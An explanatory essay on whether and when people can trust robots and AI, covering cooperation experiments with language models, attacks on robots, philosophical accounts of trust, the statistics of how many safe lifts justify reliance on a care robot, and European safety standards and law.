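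Researchers call people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty", and this experiment found none when people could talk. The experiment had no group of people playing against humans without chat, so it can't show that talking removed a penalty. People may also have treated the machines better out of self-interest. Two cooperating players earned 30 points each per round, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another. Someone who cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner can expect 150 points in total. Someone who defects from the start gets 37 points in the first round but only 17 in each later round if her partner then defects permanently, for an expected total of 105. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and for longer than humans did. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

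*People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, found that communication increases cooperation even in a single encounter, where there is no later round in which to retaliate. Fear of retaliation therefore can't be the whole explanation. The machine's behavior also matters. In an experiment with 1,152 people, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) compared chatbots that behaved selfishly, altruistically or fairly. People cooperated with the fair chatbot as much as with humans, but less with the other two. The result for the altruistic chatbot fits the warning that people take advantage of a machine they expect to be kind no matter how they treat it.

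Rewarding or punishing people for how they behave can also protect a cooperative machine. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* describes a game in which nearly 2,000 people contributed to a shared fund over several rounds. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed were machines, but the machine penalty disappeared only when players could do both.

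Games with physical robots are much rarer. Upadhyaya and Galizzi cite one in which people cooperated less with a robot than with a person but were about equally ready to retaliate against either. Karpus and colleagues cite another in which a talking robot helped people cooperate more efficiently than they managed among themselves, though they still cooperated less with it than with other humans. Both results resemble those for software, but they come from laboratories, where people can't physically mistreat the robot.

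### Robots under attack

In a Japanese shopping mall, the roboticist Dražen Brščić and his colleagues saw children repeatedly block a robot's path, insult it, and punch and kick it, even when it asked them to stop. Adults in Japan had treated the AI most fairly in the trust game. Children meeting a robot in a corridor are not very comparable to adults playing a game for money, but the observations are a reason not to infer from the game that robots are safe from abuse in Japan.

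Unlike the people in the games, the children couldn't earn points by kicking a robot, so their motives were also different. Tatsuya Nomura and other researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a robot in a mall. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed what they were doing. Most also thought of the robot as humanlike, and about half believed it could perceive the abuse. So not all the children saw the robot as a mere object, and some may have abused it partly because it seemed like someone they could upset.

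Adults have attacked robots too. The robot HitchBOT travelled by asking strangers for lifts, so it relied on them to treat it well. In 2015, attackers in Philadelphia stripped it, tore off its limbs and removed its head. Their motives are unknown, though people have cited the case as evidence of hatred of robots.

In other attacks, the grievance was clearer. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a wheeled security robot to patrol the streets around its building, and homeless people nearby accused it of harassing them. Someone reportedly threw a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. Covering the sensors was a practical way to stop the robot from watching people. The charity withdrew the robot.

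Driverless cars have drawn more attacks. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked cars operated by Waymo at least two dozen times in the roughly two years after testing began in 2017. They threw rocks, tried to force cars off the road and threatened the people inside. In late 2025, a group vandalised a Waymo car in Los Angeles shortly after another Waymo car reportedly killed a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. If the cat was the reason, the attackers were punishing the company by damaging whichever of its cars they could reach.

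Jo Ann Oravec, who studies attacks on robots, distinguishes vandalism aimed at the organisation that owns a robot from attacks on the robot as if it were an individual. The distinction matters for prevention, because making a security robot friendlier won't satisfy someone who objects to being watched. Similarly, the people who attacked cars in Chandler might have done so whatever the cars looked like. People can attack a robot because they are afraid of it, because they are angry with its owner, or because they expect it not to fight back.

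Attitudes to driverless cars suggest that many people who would never vandalize a machine still think machines deserve less consideration on the road. Karpus and colleagues cite research in China in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than vehicles driven by humans. Such mistreatment is closer to algorithm exploitation than to vandalism. A driver who cuts in front of a driverless car, trusting it to brake, saves a few seconds and leaves its passengers worse off.

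Some companies try to deter abuse by making robots seem distressed. Delivery robots from Starship Technologies screech when someone picks them up, which also alerts passers-by to a theft. Researchers have proposed robots that appear to be in pain. The researcher Marieke Wieringa warns that companies could use the same technique to manipulate customers, for instance with a virtual pet that seems to suffer until its owner pays to feed it. Apparent pain might restrain an adult who would feel guilty about causing it, but a child who kicks a robot to see how it reacts may well kick it again if it screams.

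## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

In a trust game, trusting means little more than betting on what the other player will do, so a person can trust a program as easily as a stranger. Many philosophers think trust usually involves more than that. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which greatly influenced their debate, gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. People may still rely on the shop because they count on new security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. To trust the shopkeeper, they would have to count on his goodwill toward them.

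Trust and reliance also fail in different ways. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits, not his goodwill.

Suppose the old woman's robot has lifted her safely for a year. One night she slips to the floor while reaching for a glass, and the robot helps her up. She is unhurt, and she asks it not to tell her daughter, who has been talking about nursing homes. The robot tells her daughter anyway. Paro, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, already has a similar function. It can hold a basic scripted conversation and report worrying changes to caregivers, according to Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026).

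If a neighbour had helped the woman up, agreed to say nothing and then phoned the daughter, the woman could fairly say that the neighbour had betrayed her. Philosophers disagree about whether she could say the same of the robot.

### The sceptical argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that she could not. He was responding to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI systems themselves, and not only the people behind them. His argument covers AI in general, including AI in robots. It can be set out in five steps:

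1. Someone who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes that it is able to, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. People can meet all three conditions when they depend on a robot.
2. They can also meet all three when they merely rely on something. Trust requires a further expectation about motive, namely that the other party will act out of goodwill or because it recognises an obligation.
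3. A party can have goodwill only if it can care about someone, and it can have obligations only if others can hold it responsible for breaking them.
4. Robots can't care about anyone, and they can't bear responsibility for what they do.
5. Therefore people can only rely on robots. They can still trust or distrust the people and companies that make and use them.

Some philosophers leave motive out and define trust as a rational prediction that someone will do what one needs.

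| Account of trust | What the trusted party needs | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A record that supports a prediction | AI can have this, but it amounts to reliance |
| Affective | Goodwill, and being moved by the fact that someone is counting on it | AI can't feel anything toward anyone |
| Normative | A commitment that it can be blamed for breaking | AI can't be held responsible |

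To show that prediction isn't enough for trust, Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him to behave, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about software that helps doctors make decisions.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which anyone willing to call a good prediction "trust" will reject. Ryan also argues that talk of trustworthy AI diminishes trust between people, encourages them to see machines as human, and lets companies avoid responsibility. These may be good reasons to avoid the phrase, but they don't show that AI can't be trustworthy.

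The report about the fall raises another difficulty for Ryan's view that people can at most be disappointed in a machine. For Ryan, disappointment is the proper response when something doesn't work as expected, but the robot was entirely reliable as an alarm for the daughter. The woman's complaint is that it worked for the daughter and against her.

Baier's account describes that complaint better. She imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. Even if the babysitter means well, she has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to her. Similarly, a friend who hears about someone's troubles and sets out to fix them uninvited is a poor confidante. The woman had entrusted the robot with lifting her, not with managing her relationship with her daughter. A sceptic can agree that someone overstepped, but would say it was whoever set up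 the reports.

### Trust without goodwill

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of information, avoids the question of motive in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*. She analyses "e-trust", or trust in digital settings, and concentrates on programs that deal with one another. These programs have no feelings and need no moral norms. One program trusts another when it delegates a task without supervising, because the other has succeeded in a large enough share of past attempts at similar tasks. That share must exceed a threshold high enough to make delegating a better choice for the first program than doing the task itself.

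Taddeo measures the level of e-trust by the time and energy that the trusting program must still spend on doing or checking the task, using the formula *y* = (1 − 2*x*)³. Here *x* is the share of its resources that the program spends, from 0 to 1, and *y* runs from 1 for complete trust to −1 for complete distrust. A program that spends nothing scores 1, one that spends a quarter of its resources scores 0.125, and one that spends half scores 0. Taddeo offers no measurements to support the exponent of 3, and allows other odd exponents for more or less friendly surroundings.

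The formula works poorly for a bedridden person. The old woman barely supervises the robot because she can't get up to look at it, so she would score close to 1 even if it terrified her. Taddeo could reply that e-trust also requires the truster to choose based on the other party's record. That requirement would exclude the woman, but it also means that the formula alone can't distinguish trust from helplessness. Taddeo only sketches how the analysis might extend to humans.

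Her account does help explain the woman's mistake. Taddeo points out that an agent may be trustworthy for collecting data about a user but not for protecting that user's privacy. So a year of safe lifts was no evidence that the robot would keep a secret. After the report, the robot has a worse record for secrecy and a better one for raising the alarm. But Taddeo's account gives the woman no way to say that anyone has wronged her, only a reason to delegate differently next time.

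Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, thinks that people can trust machines at different levels, depending on how autonomous the machine is, how much the person risks, and whether they interact directly. Tavani's four levels loosely follow James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, which Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains. A plain hoist has ethical effects, since it can hurt someone. A robot that automatically reports every fall has an ethical response built in. A robot that weighed the woman's privacy against the chance of a hidden fracture would apply general principles to her situation. A full ethical agent can judge a wide variety of situations and often justify its judgements.

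A robot that could weigh privacy against danger would be closer to something a person could trust in Baier's sense. She notes that people usually give those they trust some discretion over how to look after what is entrusted to them. Ryan agrees that a trusted friend must sometimes break a confidence, for example if the secret is that someone is holding a politician captive in his basement. But discretion also makes a robot less predictable, so the woman would find it easier to rely on one that always reports falls.

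Tavani imagines a future car with a humanlike robot driver, Johnny-Bot, which refuses to run a red light when his wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. According to Ryan, Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to say Johnny-Bot had betrayed him, because its programming left it no alternative. By Baier's test, he would then only be relying on Johnny-Bot, not trusting it.

Tavani and his colleague Buechner have also argued that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines. This is realistic, since the woman may trust "the care I get at home" without knowing who controls which part of it. Ryan replies with Buechner and Tavani's own example of an airline. A passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of its staff, so trusting an organisation doesn't mean trusting each of its parts, and certainly not its computers.

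### Trusting a rope

Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, treats this as literal trust. In this sense, to trust something to do a job is to take for granted that it will, and to tend to dismiss doubts about it.

Nguyen's best example is a beginning climber halfway up a wall. She relies on the rope for her life, and she may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, but she can't stop worrying about it. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off from a little above their last anchor until they are bored. A climber who has done this no longer thinks about the rope. She relied on it before the training too, so trust must be something more than reliance.

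Nguyen also explains betrayal in a way that doesn't require goodwill. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or shaking hands, which never had any intentions toward them, because they had made memory and hands part of how they think and act. A sudden failure of a car's steering provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsing bookshelf, which is merely annoying, because the driver had been using the car almost as an extension of her body.

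After a year, the old woman may rely on the robot to get up as unthinkingly as she once relied on her legs. The report then shocks her because something she treated almost as part of herself turns out to have been working for someone else too. Nguyen warns of a related danger, that people who build a complex technology into their lives often don't know whom they have let in. Its makers can also change how it works without users noticing.

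Still, this reply doesn't refute much of the sceptical argument. Nguyen doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism, or that they betray people in exactly the way other people do. Ryan could accept everything Nguyen says about the rope and still deny that robots can be trusted in the moral sense. An unquestioning attitude may also be a mistake. Nguyen calls people gullible if they are too quick to build new technology into their lives. Like Nguyen, Tallant holds that people really do trust objects, though he advises against it in the title of his paper, *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*.

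### Is trust a choice?

In 2012 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that most accounts of trust are wrong to begin with separate individuals, who then create a relationship by deciding to trust each other. The social scientist Diego Gambetta, for example, defined trust as the probability a person assigns to someone else doing a particular thing. On this individualist view, trust also creates obligations. If a traveller asks a stranger to watch her bag and he walks away from it, he owes her an explanation.

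Coeckelbergh prefers a social view, in which trust is already part of people's relationships. Children do not assess their parents and then decide to trust them. An individualist might answer that people trust by default until they have a reason not to. Coeckelbergh thinks this still treats trust too much as something a person can change at will. In his view, people are often drawn into trust or mistrust, sometimes against good reasons. Coliva (2025) supports part of this view in *Hinge trust*. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, she argues that the most basic trust, which extends to objects and surroundings as well as people, comes before the ability to form justified beliefs.

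Coeckelbergh identifies three preconditions for trust between humans:

- They can use language, including the language of promises and expectations.
- They are free. Nobody can force the truster to trust, and the trusted person could misuse the trust.
- They stand in a social relation. Individualists think people construct such relations, while on the social view trust grows out of them.

He accepted that the robots of 2012 had neither language nor freedom in the required sense. But if a robot seems to have them, people may treat it as a "quasi-other" and can have what he calls virtual trust or quasi-trust in it. He also thought that a robot needn't seem like a person to be trusted, because people who live with one for long enough may form a bond with it and come to trust it. People can always judge a robot by whether it does its job.

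On the individualist view, the old woman's position looks worse than she may have realised. She asked the robot to keep quiet about her fall, and if it answered politely, she may have thought it had agreed. But if its software reports every fall, the robot wasn't free to keep such an agreement. She wasn't very free to refuse its help either, if nobody else could lift her before noon. On the social view, she may never have decided at any particular moment to trust the robot. It was part of her mornings, and after the report she is uncertain about the whole arrangement, including her daughter's place in it.

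Coeckelbergh expects cultures to differ in how readily they trust robots. For instance, he thinks people in cultures that highly value individual freedom will be less likely to see a robot as free enough to trust. He offers this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

His most contentious claim is that creating the right appearance supports trust, even if critics call it deception. He regards appearances as part of a "social game" that humans play too. He draws on Kant's argument that people become better by pretending to be better than they are.

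This comparison doesn't work well for robots. A man who acts kindly for long enough may become kinder, but a warm voice doesn't change the software that sends the reports. People also know that good manners are partly a performance, whereas the woman may not know what the robot's voice leaves out. Coeckelbergh himself acknowledges that such a robot has to seem a different kind of thing from what it is, as well as a better one.

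Baier proposes that proper trust should survive both parties' becoming conscious of it, which suggests a way to separate harmless appearances from deceptive ones. One could extend this by asking whether the woman's trust would survive her learning why the robot looks and sounds as it does. Suppose it glances at her shoulder before taking hold of it, and she learns that engineers added the glance to show her where its hand will go. She has no reason to trust it less. But if a hushed voice made her think the conversation was private, her trust would probably end when she saw the list of people who receive the reports.

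Appearance can help produce trust, as Coeckelbergh says, but the charge of deception is fair when that trust depends on a false impression. He partly accepts this and recommends adjusting people's expectations, perhaps through a robot's looks. He also quotes the computer scientist Rosalind Picard's warning that people may expect humanlike understanding from characters that seem human.

Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, also rejects the idea that trust is reliability with something added. In his view, people first feel empathy for a robot and so come to treat it as a sort of someone, which he calls an "otheroid". Through dealing with it over a long time, they then develop basic trust in it. Safdari (2023), in *From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation*, distinguishes basic trust from the secondary trust that people reach by weighing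 evidence.

Safdari's account probably comes closest to how the woman would feel. She and the robot have been through a year of difficult mornings together, and now it has told on her. But a swindler who visited every morning could build up the same empathy and history with her. Safdari may have explained how people come to trust robots, but Ryan argues that robots aren't suitable objects of trust, even if people do trust them. The woman's empathy for her robot doesn't show whether he is right.

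### A robot that promises

Coeckelbergh expected critics to dismiss as science fiction robots that seem to use language like people. A robot with a modern language model could now ask the woman why she wants to hide her fall, sympathise with her about nursing homes, and say "I won't tell anyone."

Some of the sceptical argument is now out of date. Ryan describes a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined responses, which is a poor description of a system that composes new answers from what it learned in training. He also limited his argument to AI designed for specific tasks and set general AI aside as speculative, but a machine that can discuss almost any subject does not fit easily into the task-specific category. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, suggests that simulated empathy could improve people's welfare but has serious pitfalls.

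Fluent speech doesn't show that a robot cares about anyone. A model trained on human writing could produce caring sentences whether or not anything mattered to it, so the sentences are weak evidence either way. If trust requires goodwill, a robot's ability to talk does little to settle whether it can be trusted or only relied on.

It makes more difference if trust depends on commitments. Nguyen reports that most philosophers have moved away from Baier's emphasis on goodwill, and cites Onora O'Neill's point that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone means taking them to have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. A woman who hears "I won't tell anyone" has an ordinary reason to think somebody has made her a commitment. Even Karen Jones, whose work Ryan uses in his case against AI, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural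 or artificial, can be trusted", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. Jones also counted firms among the things people can trust.

But a commitment means little unless whoever makes it can keep it. If the robot sent its reports through a separate program, the company, not the software that produced the promise, controlled whether the message went out. So it seems reasonable to treat the robot's promise like a receptionist's, which binds the firm she speaks for. The woman can then say that the company betrayed her, and a sceptic can agree.

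Treating promises this way would demand a lot of companies, because they can't foresee everything a fluent robot will say. They could at least make sure it doesn't promise what it can't do. Baier thinks that for trust to be proper, the trusted party should have had a chance to warn the truster if the trust is unwelcome. A robot that answers "I have to report falls to your daughter" gives that warning, so the woman may be angry, but no one has misled her.

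### Who answers for the report?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody may have enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. Ryan disagrees because he thinks companies are responsible for the safety of what they sell, even when it behaves in ways they didn't design. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to use the car's autonomy as an excuse. He worries that calling machines trustworthy would make this excuse easier, a concern close to Bryson's objection to treating robots as persons.

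The worry applies to some accounts of trust more than others. A climber who trusts a rope in Nguyen's sense can still sue the manufacturer, and Taddeo's e-trust doesn't make the trusted program responsible for anything. The danger is greater when people think of a robot as someone, or as part of a network that shares responsibility. Then the company can blame the robot, the care service can blame the company, and the woman may never find out who decided that her daughter should know.

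In her case there are several people to ask. The manufacturer decided whether an owner can switch the reports off. The seller decided how much to tell her about them, and the daughter may have turned them on. An apology from the robot might comfort her, but the reports would continue. She needs to talk to somebody who can change the setting or explain why it has to stay.

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", to avoid suggesting that the robot has goodwill. That wouldn't have helped the woman much, because the robot was reliable and she still didn't know who received its reports. *Keep Trusting* proposes keeping the word "trust" for AI but distinguishing it from trust between people. Either term could work if the seller had to tell her, before the first lift, who receives the reports and whether she can stop them.

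## When is trust in a robot warranted?

Whatever philosophers call it, the old woman's confidence in her robot can be right or wrong, and it can be right for a bad reason. She might let go of the bed rail because the robot has a pleasant voice. If the robot happens to be very safe, she comes to no harm, but the voice was not a good reason to let go.

### Right by luck

Trust is calibrated when its level suits the task, and warranted when it has the right cause. Suppose the robot completes 9,999 of 10,000 lifts safely, and the woman is exactly as confident as that record justifies. If her confidence comes from test results, it is both calibrated and warranted. If it comes from the smooth white shell, it is calibrated but not warranted, because she would be just as confident in a robot with the same shell and a slipping motor. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI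 Interaction* (2023) draws this distinction, noting that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define warranted trust for AI systems in general, and their definition also applies to robots. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change how much the person trusts it. They give the example of a polished screen interface, which often comes with a good model because a company with a large budget tends to build both. But someone whose trust comes from the interface would go on trusting the system if the model got worse.

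They also suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring someone's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. For example, a researcher could loosen the lifting robot's gripper and let the woman watch the robot lift a sandbag.

This definition covers the cause of trust but not the amount. If the woman sees three good lifts and concludes that the robot can never fail, her trust has roughly the right cause, since three dropped sandbags would have lowered it, but she trusts the robot far too much. Jacovi and colleagues come close to treating "warranted" and "calibrated" as synonyms, which makes this mistake easy to miss.

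If the woman's trust in the robot is correct only by luck, it does no harm while the robot stays the same. It becomes dangerous when the motor wears out or the company replaces the software, because her trust never depended on the motor's condition or the software.

### Measuring the gap

Engineers sometimes measure miscalibration as the gap *H* − *M*, where *H* is a person's trust and *M* is the machine's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built this measure into a chatbot and tested it with 15 people on legal, financial and hiring tasks. They counted trust as well calibrated if the gap was no more than 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks. The gap exceeded these limits at 103 of the 144 logged steps.

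Some of those gaps probably came from the estimate of *M*. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, but they have no similar way to find out how much trust it deserves. Ding and colleagues initially set *M* to 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general exam, which is weak evidence of how well it handles a legal dispute. Participants' trust started between 0.54 and 0.75, so the system classified all 15 as undertrusting before they had used it. After that, *M* changed only when an observer tagged an event as good or bad and scored its severity. The gap therefore partly measures disagreement between the participants and the researchers.

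*M* is no easier to estimate for a robot. It varies with the task, the room and the person, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a short test. A tolerance that seems strict for a chatbot would be far too loose for lifting a person. If *M* were simply the success rate, a woman who completely trusted (1.00) a robot that dropped her one time in twenty (0.95) would count as well calibrated.

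The amount of trust alone is even less informative. In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score (73.2) and the lowest rate of task success (33.4%). No real people took part, so the result shows only that high trust and poor performance can occur together under plausible rules.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

To decide whether to rely on the robot, the woman needs to know how high its success rate has to be before a lift is worth the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a lift succeeds, *G* what she gains if it does, and *L* what she loses if it fails, both compared with not using the robot. On average she gains *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

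*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The 43% break-even point in the trust game comes from the same rule, with a gain of 40 points and a loss of 30.

For the lift, suppose the value of getting up this morning, *G*, is 1 and the loss from a fall that breaks her hip, *L*, is 1,000. The robot then has to succeed more than 1,000 times out of 1,001, or about 99.9% of the time.

A woman who used a robot exactly at this threshold once a day would have a 31% chance of a fall within a year. If she finds that unacceptable, she thinks a broken hip is worse than 1,000 missed mornings and should use a larger *L*. She may also want a margin above the threshold, because the rule is based only on averages and she might not recover from a single bad fall.

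The threshold also depends on the alternative. If nobody else can come before noon and she is getting pressure sores, being lifted now is worth more to her, and raising *G* to 10 lowers the required success rate to 99.0%. If a nurse is standing by the bed, the robot should be about as safe as the nurse, who may also occasionally drop someone.

The success rate needed to justify trust also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A care company saves wages each time the robot lifts the woman, but she could break a hip if a lift fails, so the company would accept a lower success rate than she should.

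### Three thousand lifts

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets the 99.9% threshold takes just under 3,000 lifts in a row without a failure. If the robot fails with probability *f* each time, the chance of *n* lifts in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To support the claim that *f* is below 1 in 1,001, the run must be long enough that a robot failing that often would complete it only 5% of the time, so *n* is found by solving (1,000/1,001)ⁿ = 0.05. Statisticians estimate this number by dividing 3 by the failure rate they want to rule out.

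| Loss from a failure, if a success is worth 1 | Required success rate | Failure-free lifts needed | Time at one lift a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 32 | A month |
| 100 | 99.0% | 302 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | About 3,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | About 30,000 | 82 years |

The woman's year of safe lifts is therefore weak evidence. It rules out only failure rates above about 0.8%, which is eight times the limit. A robot that dropped people once in every 200 lifts would have a 16% chance of getting through the year without dropping her. A manufacturer with 100 robots could collect the 3,000 lifts in a month. If one of those lifts failed, the total needed would rise to about 4,750.

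"95% confidence" means that a robot right at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance the robot is safe enough. A company that tested twenty prototypes right at the limit and sold whichever one passed could truthfully quote the same confidence level.

The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- Each lift has the same chance of failure, and failures are independent of one another.
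- The test lifts resemble the lifts in people's homes.
- The testers record every failure, and count the right things as failures.
- The robot in the home works the same way as the robot in the test.

The second assumption can fail in a new home, where the carpet may be thicker, the bed lower and the light worse. Three thousand lifts of healthy volunteers are also weak evidence of how the robot will handle a frail woman who grabs its arm in fright. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) therefore argues that any safety claim should specify the intended users, the task, the surroundings, the kinds of contact allowed and any training it assumes.

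A software update can make the last assumption false. If the update changes only the robot's voice, and separate software controls the arms, the lifting record probably still applies. But some robots may use one learned model for both speech and movement. If the company retrains that model, the 3,000 lifts are evidence about the old version rather than the one now controlling the arms. An update can also make the first assumption false by causing every robot of that type to fail in the same week.

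Repeating the whole test after every update would be safest, but it could delay urgent repairs. A company could instead rerun the lifts with weighted dummies, then send the update to a few closely watched homes before the rest. This would provide weaker evidence than a full test, and the company should say so.

Engineers can also learn from lifts that nearly went wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a safety margin of 1 − *F*/*F*max, where *F* is the contact force and *F*max is the largest force that is safe for that person. If the limit were 100 newtons and the robot pressed with 80, the margin would be 0.2. If the margins shrank from 0.5 to 0.05 over a month, that would be a warning even if nobody had been hurt.

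Pagliarani and colleagues propose that the robot estimate a cautious lower bound on this margin before it moves. If the bound isn't above zero, the robot should switch to a fallback, which for the woman might mean lowering her back onto the bed. Such methods could reveal a problem long before 3,000 lifts, but they depend on how well engineers have modelled the contact and the person's movements. A plain count of successes would also hide the significance of a single unexplained lunge, which Pagliarani and colleagues warn may matter more than many normal trials.

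### What a clean record leaves out

Knowing when a robot is likely to fail matters even if its record so far is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but becomes useful once people know which cases it gets right. Suppose two robots each fail one lift in 500, one at random and the other only when a blanket is caught under the patient's legs. The second is much safer if its operator knows this and moves the blanket before lifting. It would be safer still if it could detect the blanket and refuse to lift.

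A good record also doesn't show that the robot's aims match the user's. The robot that told the daughter about the fall did what its makers designed it to do. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep to some "contract", or specified behaviour, and that each contract needs its own evidence. A perfect lifting record wouldn't show, for example, that an update had made the robot recommend the manufacturer's mattresses.

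The risk of hacking makes past performance even less informative. Tests like the 3,000 lifts measure accidents, which happen more or less at random, but an attacker chooses when to act and could use one flaw to control every robot of the same model. The relevant evidence is what specialists find when they try to break in, and how quickly the company fixes it.

Being able to check and stop the robot lowers the success rate it needs. If the woman can stop a bad lift early enough to get a bruise instead of a broken hip, *L* might fall from 1,000 to 50, and the required success rate from 99.9% to 98%. But she has to be able to reach the stop, and using it has to be safe. A button across the room doesn't help if she can't get out of bed, and cutting the power while the robot is holding her could cause the fall she was trying to prevent. A safe stop would hold her still or lower her slowly.

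Finally, someone should be answerable for harm. A manufacturer that has to pay when its robot breaks someone's hip has a reason to prevent such injuries, even after the sale, when the buyer has little bargaining power left. But that reason is weak if the company can go bankrupt, or if insurance costs less than better motors.

### Evidence the user can't gather

The woman can't test the robot's software for security flaws or lift 3,000 people with it. Other people have to run these tests for her, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as gaining trust "by proxy". She then depends on those testers as well as on the robot.

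The same test for warranted trust applies to certificates. A certificate is good evidence that a robot is safe if the laboratory would have refused it to a dangerous one, but a label that the manufacturer would have printed either way is no better evidence than the robot's smooth white shell.

Much of this testing follows published standards. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its revised first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people and consumer products. It therefore does not cover a robot that lifts someone out of bed at home, even if the robot's arm came from a factory robot.

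The standard has legal weight in the European Union, where a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2025 versions of both parts of ISO 10218 to the list in September 2026. That list falls under the old machinery law and expires on 20 January 2027. After that, the presumption will apply only if the Commission lists the standard under the new law.

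The older version of ISO 10218 required one reliability level for robots' safety controls in general. The revision largely drops this requirement, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The old level corresponds to less than one dangerous control-system failure per million hours. It doesn't measure how often a learned model misjudges a scene, and a model can mistake a woman's arm for a fold in a blanket even when every sensor and circuit is working perfectly.

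ISO 13482 is closer to her case because it covers personal care robots, including some that physically assist people. It was first published in 2014, well before companies began running robots on large learned models.

Cutting the power makes many industrial robots safer, but a two-legged humanoid robot may then fall on someone nearby. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. The standard concerns workplaces, so a humanoid carer in a bedroom would need further rules.

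### What European law will require

Several of the conditions for warranted trust will become legal requirements in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders, and machines to keep evidence of changes to their software. Machines must also have a working stop control and must not drop anything they are holding. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

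The Regulation has a stricter procedure, with an independent assessor, for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in someone's home. It may not cover a model that the company trained and then froze before sale, although such a model can be just as hard to inspect. If it doesn't, some manufacturers may be able to assess their learned safety systems themselves.

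The procedure also applies only to the safety functions. A manufacturer could let a learned model plan the lift and use a simpler, separate controller to limit force and speed. This design is sensible because engineers can test the simple controller much more thoroughly, but it leaves some dangers uncovered. For example, a limit on grip strength stops the robot from crushing the woman but doesn't stop it from holding her too loosely.

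Legal and statistical evidence also differ after a software update. Under the Regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A planned update that changed how the robot lifts would fall outside this definition, even if it made the 3,000 earlier lifts irrelevant. The manufacturer still has to assess changes in behaviour it could foresee when it sold the robot, but the Regulation doesn't specify how many lifts to repeat after an update.

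The rules on records are similarly limited. Self-evolving machines must be able to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks. If the robot drops the woman, useful data may exist, but this rule doesn't give her or her daughter a right to see it.

The European Union's AI Act was meant to fill some of these gaps, with duties covering training data, human oversight and quality management for high-risk systems. However, under a July 2026 amendment, those duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The text published by the Council of the European Union instead requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that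 no official AI standards exist yet under the Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

Critics think this leaves people unprotected. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a man stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The article calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo".

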